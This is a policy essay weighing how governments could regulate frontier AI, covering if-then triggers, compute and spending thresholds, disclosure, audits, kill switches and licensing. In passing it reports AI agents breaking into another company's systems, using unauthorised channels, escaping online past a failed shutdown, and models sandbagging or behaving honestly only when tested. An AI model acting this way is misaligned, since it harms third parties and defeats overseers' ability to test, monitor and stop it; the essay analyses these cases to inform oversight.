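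The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. A hastily written rule might prevent only half the harm in its first year, before officials learn enough to fix it, and it might be hard to repeal. Suppose keeping the rule in force after the first year costs another 10. Society bears this cost under either policy if the danger is real, but otherwise only if officials acted early and cannot repeal the rule. Both problems favour waiting. But officials might need two years to learn the truth rather than one, which favours acting early because it raises the expected loss from a real danger from 30 to 51.

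| Assumption | Cost of acting now | Cost of waiting | Act now if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The early rule works and officials can repeal it | 5 | 35*p* | 14% |
| The early rule prevents only half the harm in its first year | 5 + 15*p* | 35*p* | 25% |
| Officials cannot repeal the early rule | 15 | 45*p* | 33% |
| The rule has both faults | 15 + 15*p* | 45*p* | 50% |
| Officials need two years to learn the truth | 5 | 56*p* | 9% |

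Officials could also adopt a cheaper rule to produce evidence. Suppose a reporting rule costs 1 and prevents no harm itself, but the reports show after six months whether the danger is real. Officials would then face only about half the year's risk before adopting the full rule, so the expected cost is 1 + 20*p*. This is better than waiting if *p* is above about 7%, and better than adopting the full rule immediately if *p* is below 20%. Anyone whose estimate of *p* lies between those figures should favor requiring reports now and deciding about restrictions when they come in.

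All these numbers are invented, and some critics doubt that anyone can supply real ones. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimating the probability of catastrophe from advanced AI is not meaningful, because no past data exist to calibrate the estimate. They are right that a precise figure would be misleading. But officials who refuse to estimate must still decide whether to pass the rule, and in the first version of the example, declining to pass it makes sense only if the danger is less than 14% likely. The objection is stronger for the largest harms. If the possible loss were 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold would fall to 1.6%, and people have little basis for telling a 1% danger from a 3% one.

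### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53, and said AI rules must rest on empirical evidence and science. Several of the state's members of Congress had also opposed the bill, arguing there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. The same year, the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote that policymakers should hold the risks to "a high evidentiary standard" if they were to pursue "highly committal" policy.

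Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that high demands for proof favour inaction, because the available evidence is not a fair sample of the risks. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others, and a system can work well for a long time before it fails disastrously, as the space shuttle Challenger did after nine successful launches.

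Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because the documents could help an opponent in court. If companies follow this advice, a government that waits for evidence of danger before requiring safety records could wait a very long time.

Casper and his co-authors also compare calls for more evidence about AI with the campaigns that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used to delay regulation. They point out that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had industry affiliations that it did not disclose. Readers should have known about those ties, but the ties do not show that the argument was wrong. The tobacco comparison is imperfect. By 1964 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, and the industry was disputing strong evidence, whereas in 2024 much of the evidence about catastrophic risks from AI did not yet exist.

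Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these help supply the missing knowledge. They propose 15 measures, including registering frontier models, reporting incidents, documenting shutdown procedures and protecting whistleblowers.

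They also answer the objection that such measures would lead to heavier regulation. If that happened, they write, it would be because the information had persuaded policymakers to go further. This is mostly right, but definitions can carry over too. Later legislators often copy them from an earlier law, as New York and Illinois did with California's template, so a poor definition in a reporting law could determine which companies a licensing law covers.

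Bommasani and a larger group took a position much closer to Casper's in *Science* in July 2025. They warned that people have used "evidence-based policy" to justify inaction, and gave the same examples of tobacco and fossil fuels. They also noted that fields differ in what they accept as evidence. Health policy relies on randomised trials and observational data, while economic policy also uses theory and forecasts. AI policy has no settled standard, so a demand for "evidence" is unclear until someone says which kind.

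The *Science* article recommends policies that generate evidence. Under its proposals, governments would encourage testing before release, require companies to tell the public more about their safety practices, and monitor harms after release. They would also protect outside researchers, because someone who jailbreaks a model to test its safeguards usually breaks the developer's terms of service and risks losing access or facing legal action.

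By mid-2025, the two camps agreed on most of the first steps. Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor all belonged to the writing group of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. AEI notes that three US states have since enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The two camps still disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it restricts a model. The waiting example suggests that a restriction should require more evidence than a reporting rule, because it is more burdensome and does more damage if badly designed, but the example does not suggest requiring proof.

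### How early rules can fix mistakes in law

prof serious (2026), in *Regulating What We Do Not Understand*, thinks that lawmakers should wait for evidence of harm and prepare to react quickly. The writer, a chartered engineer who uses a pen name, is used to working under safety codes and does not object to regulation as such. The worry is that rules based on speculative harms can entrench assumptions, protect established companies and obstruct the experiments that people need to understand the risks. Governments should instead build the technical capacity to notice harm and intervene fast.

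Early AI rules rest on assumptions that already look doubtful. Compute thresholds count only the operations used in training, but Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly also improve through extra computing power when they are used. The EU's AI Act deals mainly with models that companies put on the market, so it may not cover one that escapes during testing.

Some newer proposals depend on terms that nobody has defined well enough to enforce. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) discusses calls to pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that produces better AI systems. He asks whether a ban would apply to a company that uses a coding agent to improve its training software. Such a ban would stop much of the ordinary work at every leading developer, but if ordinary work were exempt, the company could probably describe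 most of its research that way.

These are good reasons to write early rules cautiously, with expiry dates and definitions that officials can update. The case for relying on quick reactions is weaker, because governments cannot observe most of what happens inside AI companies unless the companies tell them. Even OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. A government that wanted to watch closely would need some of the reporting rules that Casper and colleagues recommend.

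Legislatures are also slow. In less than a month, British officials went from seeing no rise in exploitation to reporting a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, while most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after it passed. Reacting to evidence works well when harm starts small and officials can reverse it, but not for a pandemic or for an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

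### If-then rules

An if-then rule lets lawmakers act early without imposing the full burden right away. The law sets a duty now, but the duty takes effect only when a model reaches a stated level of danger. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He mostly discusses voluntary promises by companies but expects regulators to enforce them eventually.

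His main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The trigger is a model whose advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He imagines someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months to spend, but no deep expertise. The developer could then release the model only in a form from which a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice. It would also have to store the weights securely enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. If it could not do both, it should not release or even keep the model.

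People who disagree about how soon the danger will arrive can accept the same if-then rule. Those who expect it soon can expect strong protections soon, and those who doubt it will ever arrive expect to pay for little more than testing. If the tests in the waiting example cost 1 and worked perfectly, society would pay the 5 for full protections only if the danger were real. The if-then rule would then be better than either waiting or acting fully now for any *p* between about 3% and 80%. Transformer pointed out in 2024 that Bommasani's group wanted something very similar, a "blueprint" that matches possible conditions to policy responses.

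But nobody can test directly for Karnofsky's trigger, because that would mean having people make and release a weapon. Developers use easier substitutes, such as biology questions or laboratory tasks with harmless materials. A model may pass these long before it could guide a real attack, so Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer and applying the protections once tests show that the trigger is near. A wider buffer is safer but burdens more models that are harmless.

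In September 2024 he thought it was probably too early for governments to prescribe specific if-then commitments, but he imagined that the practices might be mature enough for regulation in about two years. That time has passed, and several leading developers have weakened their promises to pause instead of making them more precise. This strengthens the case for putting triggers into law, where a company cannot drop them, but it also leaves legislators with less tested practice to copy than he hoped.

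*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an online forum post, argues that companies should pause now because AI has already reached, or nearly reached, the triggers that people might have chosen in 2020, such as apparently deceptive behaviour. The post is right that people are tempted to change a trigger once it has been reached. But models have behaved deceptively in tests without causing a catastrophe, so this trigger may have been badly chosen. Writing a trigger into law makes it harder to abandon for convenience, but also harder to correct if it turns out to be wrong.

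### When models recognise the test

Models are increasingly able to distinguish tests from real use. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that a model could deliberately score lower on a test of dangerous abilities, either on its own or because a human instructed it to. An if-then rule gives developers a motive to instruct a model this way, since a low enough score lets them avoid the duty the rule would trigger.

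A high score is usually more trustworthy than a low one. Memorised answers can inflate scores on written questions, but a model that breaks into a well-defended test network has that skill. A model that fails may lack the skill, have had too small a budget or be deliberately underperforming. A rule triggered by test results will therefore tend to err by missing dangerous models. If the tests in the example miss a third of real dangers, the if-then rule is the best choice only when *p* is between 5% and about 27%. Above that, it is better to apply the full rule immediately, so people who think the danger is likely have the most reason to distrust a rule that depends on tests.

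Tests of how a model behaves are less reliable than tests of what it can do, because a model can pass an honesty test by behaving honestly only when it detects signs that it is being tested. Researchers can also look for signs of dishonesty in the model's internal activity, but the panel notes that independent testers would need deeper access to closed models than they usually get.

Legislators could also use triggers that do not depend on tests, such as the theft of a model's weights or an agent's unauthorised access to another computer system. OpenAI's agents began using unauthorised message boards in May, about two months before they attacked Hugging Face. A duty triggered by that behaviour could have applied before the attack if OpenAI had noticed and reported it. Such triggers work only for dangers that give some warning, and a model that can help someone make a pathogen may cause no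 smaller incident first.

For dangers of that kind, a law could require protections until the developer shows that the model lacks the dangerous ability. Several developers did something similar voluntarily in 2025, when their tests could not rule out biological risks. To lift the protections, a developer should have to show not only a low score but also that skilled testers had time, money and full access to the model, and tried hard to bring the ability out. Such a law would impose unnecessary safeguards on some harmless models, and weaker tests would increase the number of models affected.

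## Whether rules should apply to models, uses or companies

A law on frontier AI can apply to models with certain properties, to certain uses of AI or to certain companies. The choice determines who must comply and which dangers nobody is responsible for. Many laws mix these approaches. California's SB 53, for example, combines a compute threshold for models with a revenue test for companies, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains.

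### One attack under three kinds of rule

Suppose a criminal pays for access to a general-purpose model, connects it to hacking software, breaks into a hospital's network and locks the patient records until the hospital pays a ransom.

If a criminal uses an AI model to hack a hospital, a rule about uses places the main duty on the criminal, whose attack is already illegal. A use rule can also bind honest users, for example by requiring a hospital to assess the risks before it lets AI decide which patients to treat first. But the model's developer has no special duty to prevent the attack, and a criminal in a country that won't extradite them has little reason to fear punishment.

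Under a rule about models, the developer must test the model for hacking ability before release and add safeguards if the tests find it. This could prevent the attack, unless the criminal picks a model too small for the rule to cover. The rule also usually doesn't cover the hacking software, which somebody else wrote.

A rule about companies gives the developer duties that cover its whole business, such as watching for suspicious customers, vetting staff and controlling its own experiments. These duties apply whichever of its models the criminal used. They would also apply if an employee had stolen the model, or if the developer's own agents had broken into the hospital during a test, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The rule fails if the model came from a small developer or from a foreign one that the government cannot reach.

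### The case for regulating uses

Rules on use leave developers and researchers free to experiment, and apply only when somebody does something harmful. Legislators often need no new law, because fraud and hacking are illegal with or without AI. When they do need one, it can be narrow. Sexton cites the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to distribute intimate images of people without their consent. The Act punishes the person who spreads the images without putting impractical restrictions on the tool that made them.

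Users also know things that developers don't. The EU's AI Act requires developers to document the known biases in their training data. But *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that a developer probably cannot predict how the risks will differ between a bank using the model in Frankfurt and one using it in London. The banks are in a much better position to find out.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argues that use rules can be more burdensome than model rules because they reach so many more people. Its main example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025. The bill would have required all but small businesses to write risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system whose decisions could materially affect someone's access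 to things like jobs, loans or health care. It defined "decision" so broadly that a company advertising a job on social media might have had to assess the algorithm that chose who saw the advertisement.

That is mostly a flaw in one bill's definitions, and a better draft could fix it. Their other objection is harder to answer. If a model has learned in training to deceive the people it works for, its users have little chance of detecting this and no way to repair it. Rules on uses are therefore a reasonable way to handle discrimination or fake images, but a poor way to handle loss of control.

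### The case for regulating models

If ten thousand businesses use the same model, one careful test by the developer can replace ten thousand worse tests by its customers. Rules for models put the work on the few companies that can change the model. Those companies have also been easy to find. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that the largest training runs need enormous amounts of computing power and energy, which regulators can track, and that the size of a run roughly predicts how capable the model will be.

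Some harms also happen before any customer uses the model. A thief can steal its weights, or the model can attack another company during testing. A rule that applies only once customers use the model comes too late to prevent these harms.

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, recommends rules for frontier models to complement rules on how AI is used. It also suggests stricter requirements for models trained with more computing power.

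### How a compute threshold works

For a standard language model, training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of training data. The parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a word or part of a word. About two of the six operations go into making a prediction, and the other four into working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. A model with a trillion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

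6 × 10^12 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations.

This total is nine times the EU's threshold and 10% below California's. The formula counts only the parameters that a model uses for each token, and many large models use a small fraction of their parameters. If this model used a tenth, the total would be 9 × 10^24, which is also just below the EU's threshold.

The calculation covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further, for instance by rewarding it for solving problems. California also counts these later stages, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. In 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan cited estimates that these stages took 10–20% of all training compute, and many observers expected the share to rise. At 20%, the example model's total would be 1.125 × 10^26, above California's threshold.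 At 10%, it would be exactly 10^26, and the law would not apply because it covers only models above that figure.

Whether a rule covers a model this close to the threshold could depend on which work is counted. The developer might have used another model to write some of the training data, restarted a run that crashed, or tried a technique that failed. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that counting only the final run would let developers leave out much of their work. It recommends counting everything a project used, apart from existing open resources and work done only to reduce risks to society.

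### Why training compute is becoming a weaker measure

The larger problem is that training compute is a weaker guide to what a model can do than it used to be, and better accounting cannot fix that. In September 2024, the same month that California's governor vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better than other leading models at mathematics and coding. A far smaller version, o1-mini, also beat many frontier models at both, even though Ball and Ramakrishnan think its training almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations.

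Users can also make a model more capable by letting it work for longer or try a problem many times. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that a model with only 4 billion parameters matched OpenAI's larger o3-mini using a new method of this kind. The paper also describes gains from added software. Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind system that gave a language model tools such as a code browser and a debugger, became the first AI agent to discover a previously unknown security flaw.

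Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that the EU's threshold does not count computing done after training. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including it in measures of a model's performance, but this would be difficult to turn into a threshold. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. If the trillion-parameter model generated 10 million tokens while looking for a way into the hospital, it would use about 2 × 10^19 operations, less than a four-millionth of what its training took. That is far too little to affect a threshold, but it could decide whether the attack succeeds. Adding up the computing for all users would give a much larger number, but it would mostly measure the model's popularity.

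Officials could instead put duties on whoever runs the model, such as a cloud company. Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or control models in use and found that 15 could build on technology already in commercial use. But they work only if the company running the model cooperates and the user is not too skilled, and none would be adequate against a capable state running its own models. Goemans and colleagues add that a criminal's computing might not look unusual enough for a cloud company to notice, and that inspecting customers' work raises serious privacy problems.

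A developer can also copy a stronger model's abilities by training a smaller model on its outputs, which is called distillation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this among the ways to get comparable abilities with much less computing, possibly too little to reach any threshold. Legislators could count the computing used to train the stronger model towards the smaller one's total, but then a modest customer-service model trained on a frontier model's answers would also count as frontier.

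Even California's higher threshold will gradually become too broad. Only a handful of models had passed it by May 2026, but Sexton cites a projection of 239 by 2030. Regulators who have to check all of them will have less time for the few that are most dangerous.

Compute is still a good way to choose which models to examine, as long as officials do not assume that every model below a compute threshold is safe. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, when there is no finished model to test. Goemans and colleagues also concede that many of the most impressive results from added software involved models at or near the frontier.

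### The case for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that rules for frontier AI should apply to any company that spent more than $1 billion developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. They counted five to ten American firms at the frontier in 2025 and expect this group to change much more slowly than the models it produces, so legislators would not have to revise the rule as often as one based on models.

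Much of the danger they describe comes from developers' conduct or from combinations of models, rather than from the properties of any single model. A developer might fail to protect a secret training method, miss a saboteur on its staff or quietly abolish a safety committee. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. For example, a skilled agent that knows nothing about making biological weapons could be paired with a weak model that has that knowledge.

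Some supporters of regulating companies compare AI developers to banks. A manufacturer's actions do not usually make a pill more dangerous once it has left the factory, so drug law can concentrate on the product. A bank's mistakes can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so financial law pays more attention to the bank. The comparison works well for a model that runs on its developer's servers, where the developer can change it at any time, but less well for an open-weight model, which the developer no longer controls once people have downloaded it.

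Company rules also avoid having to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust, combine and retrain their models, so requiring a full report after every small change makes little sense. A company could instead report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it has found in anything it is training, storing or running, and report major decisions when it makes them.

The incidents of 2026 support applying rules to companies. The OpenAI research model that got online in September was not on sale, and the failures were largely in how the company ran its experiments.

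### Objections to the Carnegie proposal

A company might try to avoid the rule by splitting its research among several subsidiaries, each spending less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan seem right to reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be easy to spot among so few firms.

A more serious objection to company rules is that dangerous abilities may spread to developers that spend far less. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer beyond large investments in protecting critical infrastructure. They argue that companies at the frontier would still need special rules, because new dangers are likely to appear there first. That is a good reason to adopt company rules, but they don't protect a hospital from a criminal who uses a cheap open-weight model, as attackers often did in late 2026.

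Goemans and colleagues support rules for companies as one layer among several, but they warn that licensing companies could protect established firms from competition and that compliance could become a formality. A company can appoint a risk officer, hold every required meeting and still release a dangerous model, so regulators would have to examine the models as well as the paperwork.

### Revenue, spending and tested capability

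Legislators have tried several ways to narrow or replace a compute threshold. SB 1047 combined a compute threshold with a training cost of more than $100 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. The July version of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Representative Lori Trahan has since revised, combined compute, revenue and AI spending.

| What the rule measures | Example | Main weakness |
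|---|---|---|
| Training compute | EU AI Act: more than 10^25 operations | Misses small but capable models and gradually covers ordinary ones |
| Compute and training cost | SB 1047 (vetoed): more than 10^26 operations and $100 million | Misses models that are cheap to train |
| Compute and revenue | SB 53's heavier duties: more than 10^26 operations and $500 million a year | Misses well-funded start-ups with few sales |
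| Compute, revenue and AI spending | FRONTIER Act, July version: more than 10^26 operations and, over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Misses developers whose models all fall below the compute line |
| Research spending | Ball and Ramakrishnan: more than $1 billion a year | Misses dangerous models from small developers |
| Capability | Secure AI Act (proposed) | Somebody has to test a model to know whether the law applies |

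These differences would matter to a start-up that had spent $1.5 billion on AI research in each of the past three years but had earned only $100 million in total. If it had trained a model above 10^26 operations, it would not face California's heavier duties but would count as a large developer under the July FRONTIER Act. If all its models were below that threshold, only the Carnegie proposal would cover it.

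Spending needs careful definition too. The July bill counts money spent on security and evaluation, so a developer just below the spending threshold could cross it by doing more safety work. *Practical Principles* recommends excluding such spending when the work is done only to reduce risks to society. An exclusion would remove the disincentive to do safety work, but companies might then label ordinary research as safety work.

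Any fixed threshold also needs updating. While SB 53 was before California's legislature, its supporters raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed a provision letting the attorney general adjust which developers the bill covers, according to the California Assembly. The July FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. This would protect small companies as computing gets cheaper, but it would prevent officials from extending the law to smaller models if those became dangerous.

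The most direct approach is to regulate models according to what they can do. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would do this, and it could also cover a system that combines several models, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. But Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings them under the law. Researchers also disagree about which abilities and behaviours are dangerous and how to measure them.

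The EU reduces this problem by using both training compute and capabilities to decide which models face stricter duties. The duties apply automatically to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, so a developer cannot avoid them by testing less, and officials can also designate a smaller model because of its capabilities. If the criminal had attacked the hospital with a small distilled model that was unusually good at hacking, SB 53 would not have covered that model, no matter how rich its developer was. EU officials could have designated it, but only if they had learned of its capabilities before the attack.

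## What governments can require, from disclosure to limits on development

A government's requirements for frontier developers can range from publishing a safety plan to not training a stronger model. Stricter rules rely more on officials' judgement and do more damage when that judgement is wrong, so the case for them depends on stronger versions of the five premises. In early December 2026, the legally binding rules for frontier developers are mostly at the lenient end of this range. California requires disclosure, New York will do so from January, and the EU requires both disclosure and risk management. The stricter American proposals are still bills.

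### Disclosure and incident reporting

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report on each new frontier model by the time of release. They must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus forming around rules of this kind.

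Each company writes its own framework under SB 53, often in vague terms, so it can obey the law and still take large risks. The law works mainly by helping other people hold companies to account. Researchers can compare the frameworks, employees can point to promises their employer has broken, and the attorney general can sue a company that lies or ignores its own framework.

A reporting rule also depends on what counts as an incident. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the state definitions generally require harm, such as death or injury, but also cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, and the investigators found that the agents were rarely trying to deceive humans. OpenAI could therefore argue that California's law did not require it to report the most alarming AI incident so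 far. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would count any loss of control as an incident, even if it hurt nobody. That definition is better because the government most needs to hear about failures before they hurt someone.

Someone can support disclosure because they think severe harm from frontier models is plausible and companies now reveal too little, even if they aren't sure the models are dangerous. Officials need only enough skill to read companies' reports and notice false or missing ones. Disclosure imposes little burden, and requiring it early helps because the reports provide evidence for later decisions.

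### Duties to manage risk

The EU requires developers to reduce risks as well as describe them. Under the AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. An official can therefore object that a company's safeguards are too weak, even if the company has done everything it promised.

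The Act's wording is broad, so the EU published a code of practice in July 2025 that explains one way to comply. A company that signs the code's safety chapter sets out in advance how much risk it will accept. Before releasing a model, it must judge whether the risk is below that level, and if not, it must reduce the risk or hold the model back. It also sends its reasoning to the EU AI Office. Signing is voluntary. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter, but both must still comply with the Act.

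These duties began in August 2025, and officials gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The office has started with requests for information. Under the code, companies propose their own risk levels, so its effect depends heavily on whether officials reject bad proposals.

A risk management duty needs a more capable government than disclosure does. Its supporters must also believe that companies, left alone, would choose weaker safeguards than they should, because if companies already chose well, publishing their plans would be enough.

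### Outside audits

An audit has someone other than the developer check its safety work. Illinois has already passed a law requiring one every year. The FRONTIER Act would create two kinds of check, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July version. Every large developer would have an annual audit of whether it had followed its framework. The very largest would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" to assess continuously whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. A developer in this group that followed an inadequate framework would pass the audit but should fail the verifier's assessment.

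The verifier would have access to unredacted records at any time. If it decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary. The July version sets a more lenient ordinary standard, which is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If this means comparing averages, a model expected to bring $50 billion in benefits would pass despite a 5% chance of causing $500 billion in harm, because the average harm would be $25 billion. Most people would probably want a stricter safety law, especially if the developer got much of the benefit and other people bore the risk.

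Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, prefers this system to writing technical standards into the law because verifiers can adapt as the technology changes. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which supports the bill, hopes for a competitive market of verifiers accountable for real results, according to a press release carried by Capitol Releases. But competition could also reward lenient verifiers. The bill's July version tries to limit this by having the government license verifiers and requiring a yearly report to Congress on their independence.

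The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), reviewing a different proposal, questions whether a private market for verifiers is worth building. It notes that because there are only about five leading laboratories, government assessments could be faster and more independent. This argument is strong if the government will pay for enough testers. If it will not, private verifiers look more attractive, though officials still need the skill to tell a good verifier from a bad one.

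Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19 (Targeted News Service). The revised bill adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). It still relies on independent verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the July bill, has not formally joined the revision.

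### Safety standards and the power to block release

With binding standards, the government decides what is safe enough. The draft SAFE AI Act would set such standards and place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Testing before internal use matters because the Hugging Face attack began inside OpenAI.

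Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE bill on November 19. Maloy says companies should be able to show they have "done their homework" before their systems go into wide use (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). She is the bill's only Republican sponsor, which makes it the only bipartisan bill of the three that Hashim and colleagues compare. In September, a coalition including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund had asked the Senate for mandatory standards set by the government, not companies (ARI (2026)).

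Senators were then discussing a less detailed rule, a "duty of care", under which the Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026)). Such a duty is quick to write and can adapt to new dangers. But companies would not know in advance what counted as reasonable, and officials might struggle to prove that a company had violated it.

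The July version of the FRONTIER Act would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, internal use or release, but only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. A developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

In July, OpenAI found evidence of its responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face a week after the attack ended, so an emergency order issued then could have prevented a second attack but not the first. The Secretary would also have needed to show a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, although the actual attack did far less harm. SAFE's tests before internal use might have caught the problem earlier, but only if the evaluators had tested how large groups of agents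 behave together.

An order to stop a model also depends on the company being able to stop it, and in September OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed to stop one. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). This would be a small burden compared with delaying releases, and it is useful under any of the stricter systems. It would not help with open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

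A government that uses standards to block models needs to be confident that its officials can tell a dangerous model from a safe one. The SAFE bill would delay most of its standards by 18 months, which reflects how much work remains. If Congress passed it in March 2027, those standards would not apply until September 2028, although the Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately.

### Licensing

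Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the checking.

Licensing and a power to block both let officials keep a dangerous model off the market. They differ most when officials have not reached a decision. Suppose CAISI, the small federal testing centre, has three new models to examine but only enough staff for one. Companies can release the other two if the government only has a power to block, but must hold them back under licensing. Understaffing therefore makes a power to block less safe and causes longer delays under licensing.

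Legislators could soften licensing by treating a model as approved if officials do not decide within, say, 60 days. But an overworked agency would then let models through by default, which is also the main weakness of a power to block. A better compromise might let officials extend the deadline only if a test has found something specific to investigate.

Supporters of licensing need the strongest versions of the five premises. They must believe that severe harm is likely enough to justify delaying harmless models too, that lighter rules would miss too many dangerous ones, and that the government will soon be able to test models well. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory government testing before release, through the Department of Energy (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). The idea had support in both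 parties before the incidents of 2026, but those incidents have made it much easier to argue that the models are dangerous than that the government is ready to test them.

### What the White House has already imposed

The federal government has moved towards approving models before release without passing a licensing law. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, offered developers a voluntary review of up to 30 days before release and explicitly created no licensing requirement. By December, Hashim and colleagues described approval before release as the administration's current approach.

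In October, the White House set up the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). At its first meeting, the group commissioned a report on the risks AI poses in cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models, and asked for an incident reporting system (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). The SI Force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

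Neither the voluntary review nor the audit deadline legally binds a developer. An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it cannot impose fines on private companies without authority from Congress. A company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor might be sued for deceiving the public, but one that openly refused would break no AI law. The government could still use other powers against it, such as cancelling its contracts or designating it a supply-chain risk, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

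A statute could restrain the government as well as the companies. Under the July FRONTIER Act, any federal body could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's emergency orders. A company would gain a hearing, published grounds and a time limit, but officials would lose some flexibility if a danger didn't fit the statute's definition. Partly on these grounds, Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticised a draft that Anthropic had circulated among lawmakers. He argued that the draft was weaker than FRONTIER and might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is now.

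### Penalties and liability

| Measure | Main duty | Coverage | Penalty or sanction | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents | Heavier duties above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Up to $1 million per violation | In force |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Similar, with a 72-hour incident deadline | Closely matches California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
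| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Above 10^25 operations, or designated by officials | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover; withdrawal from the market | In force and enforceable |
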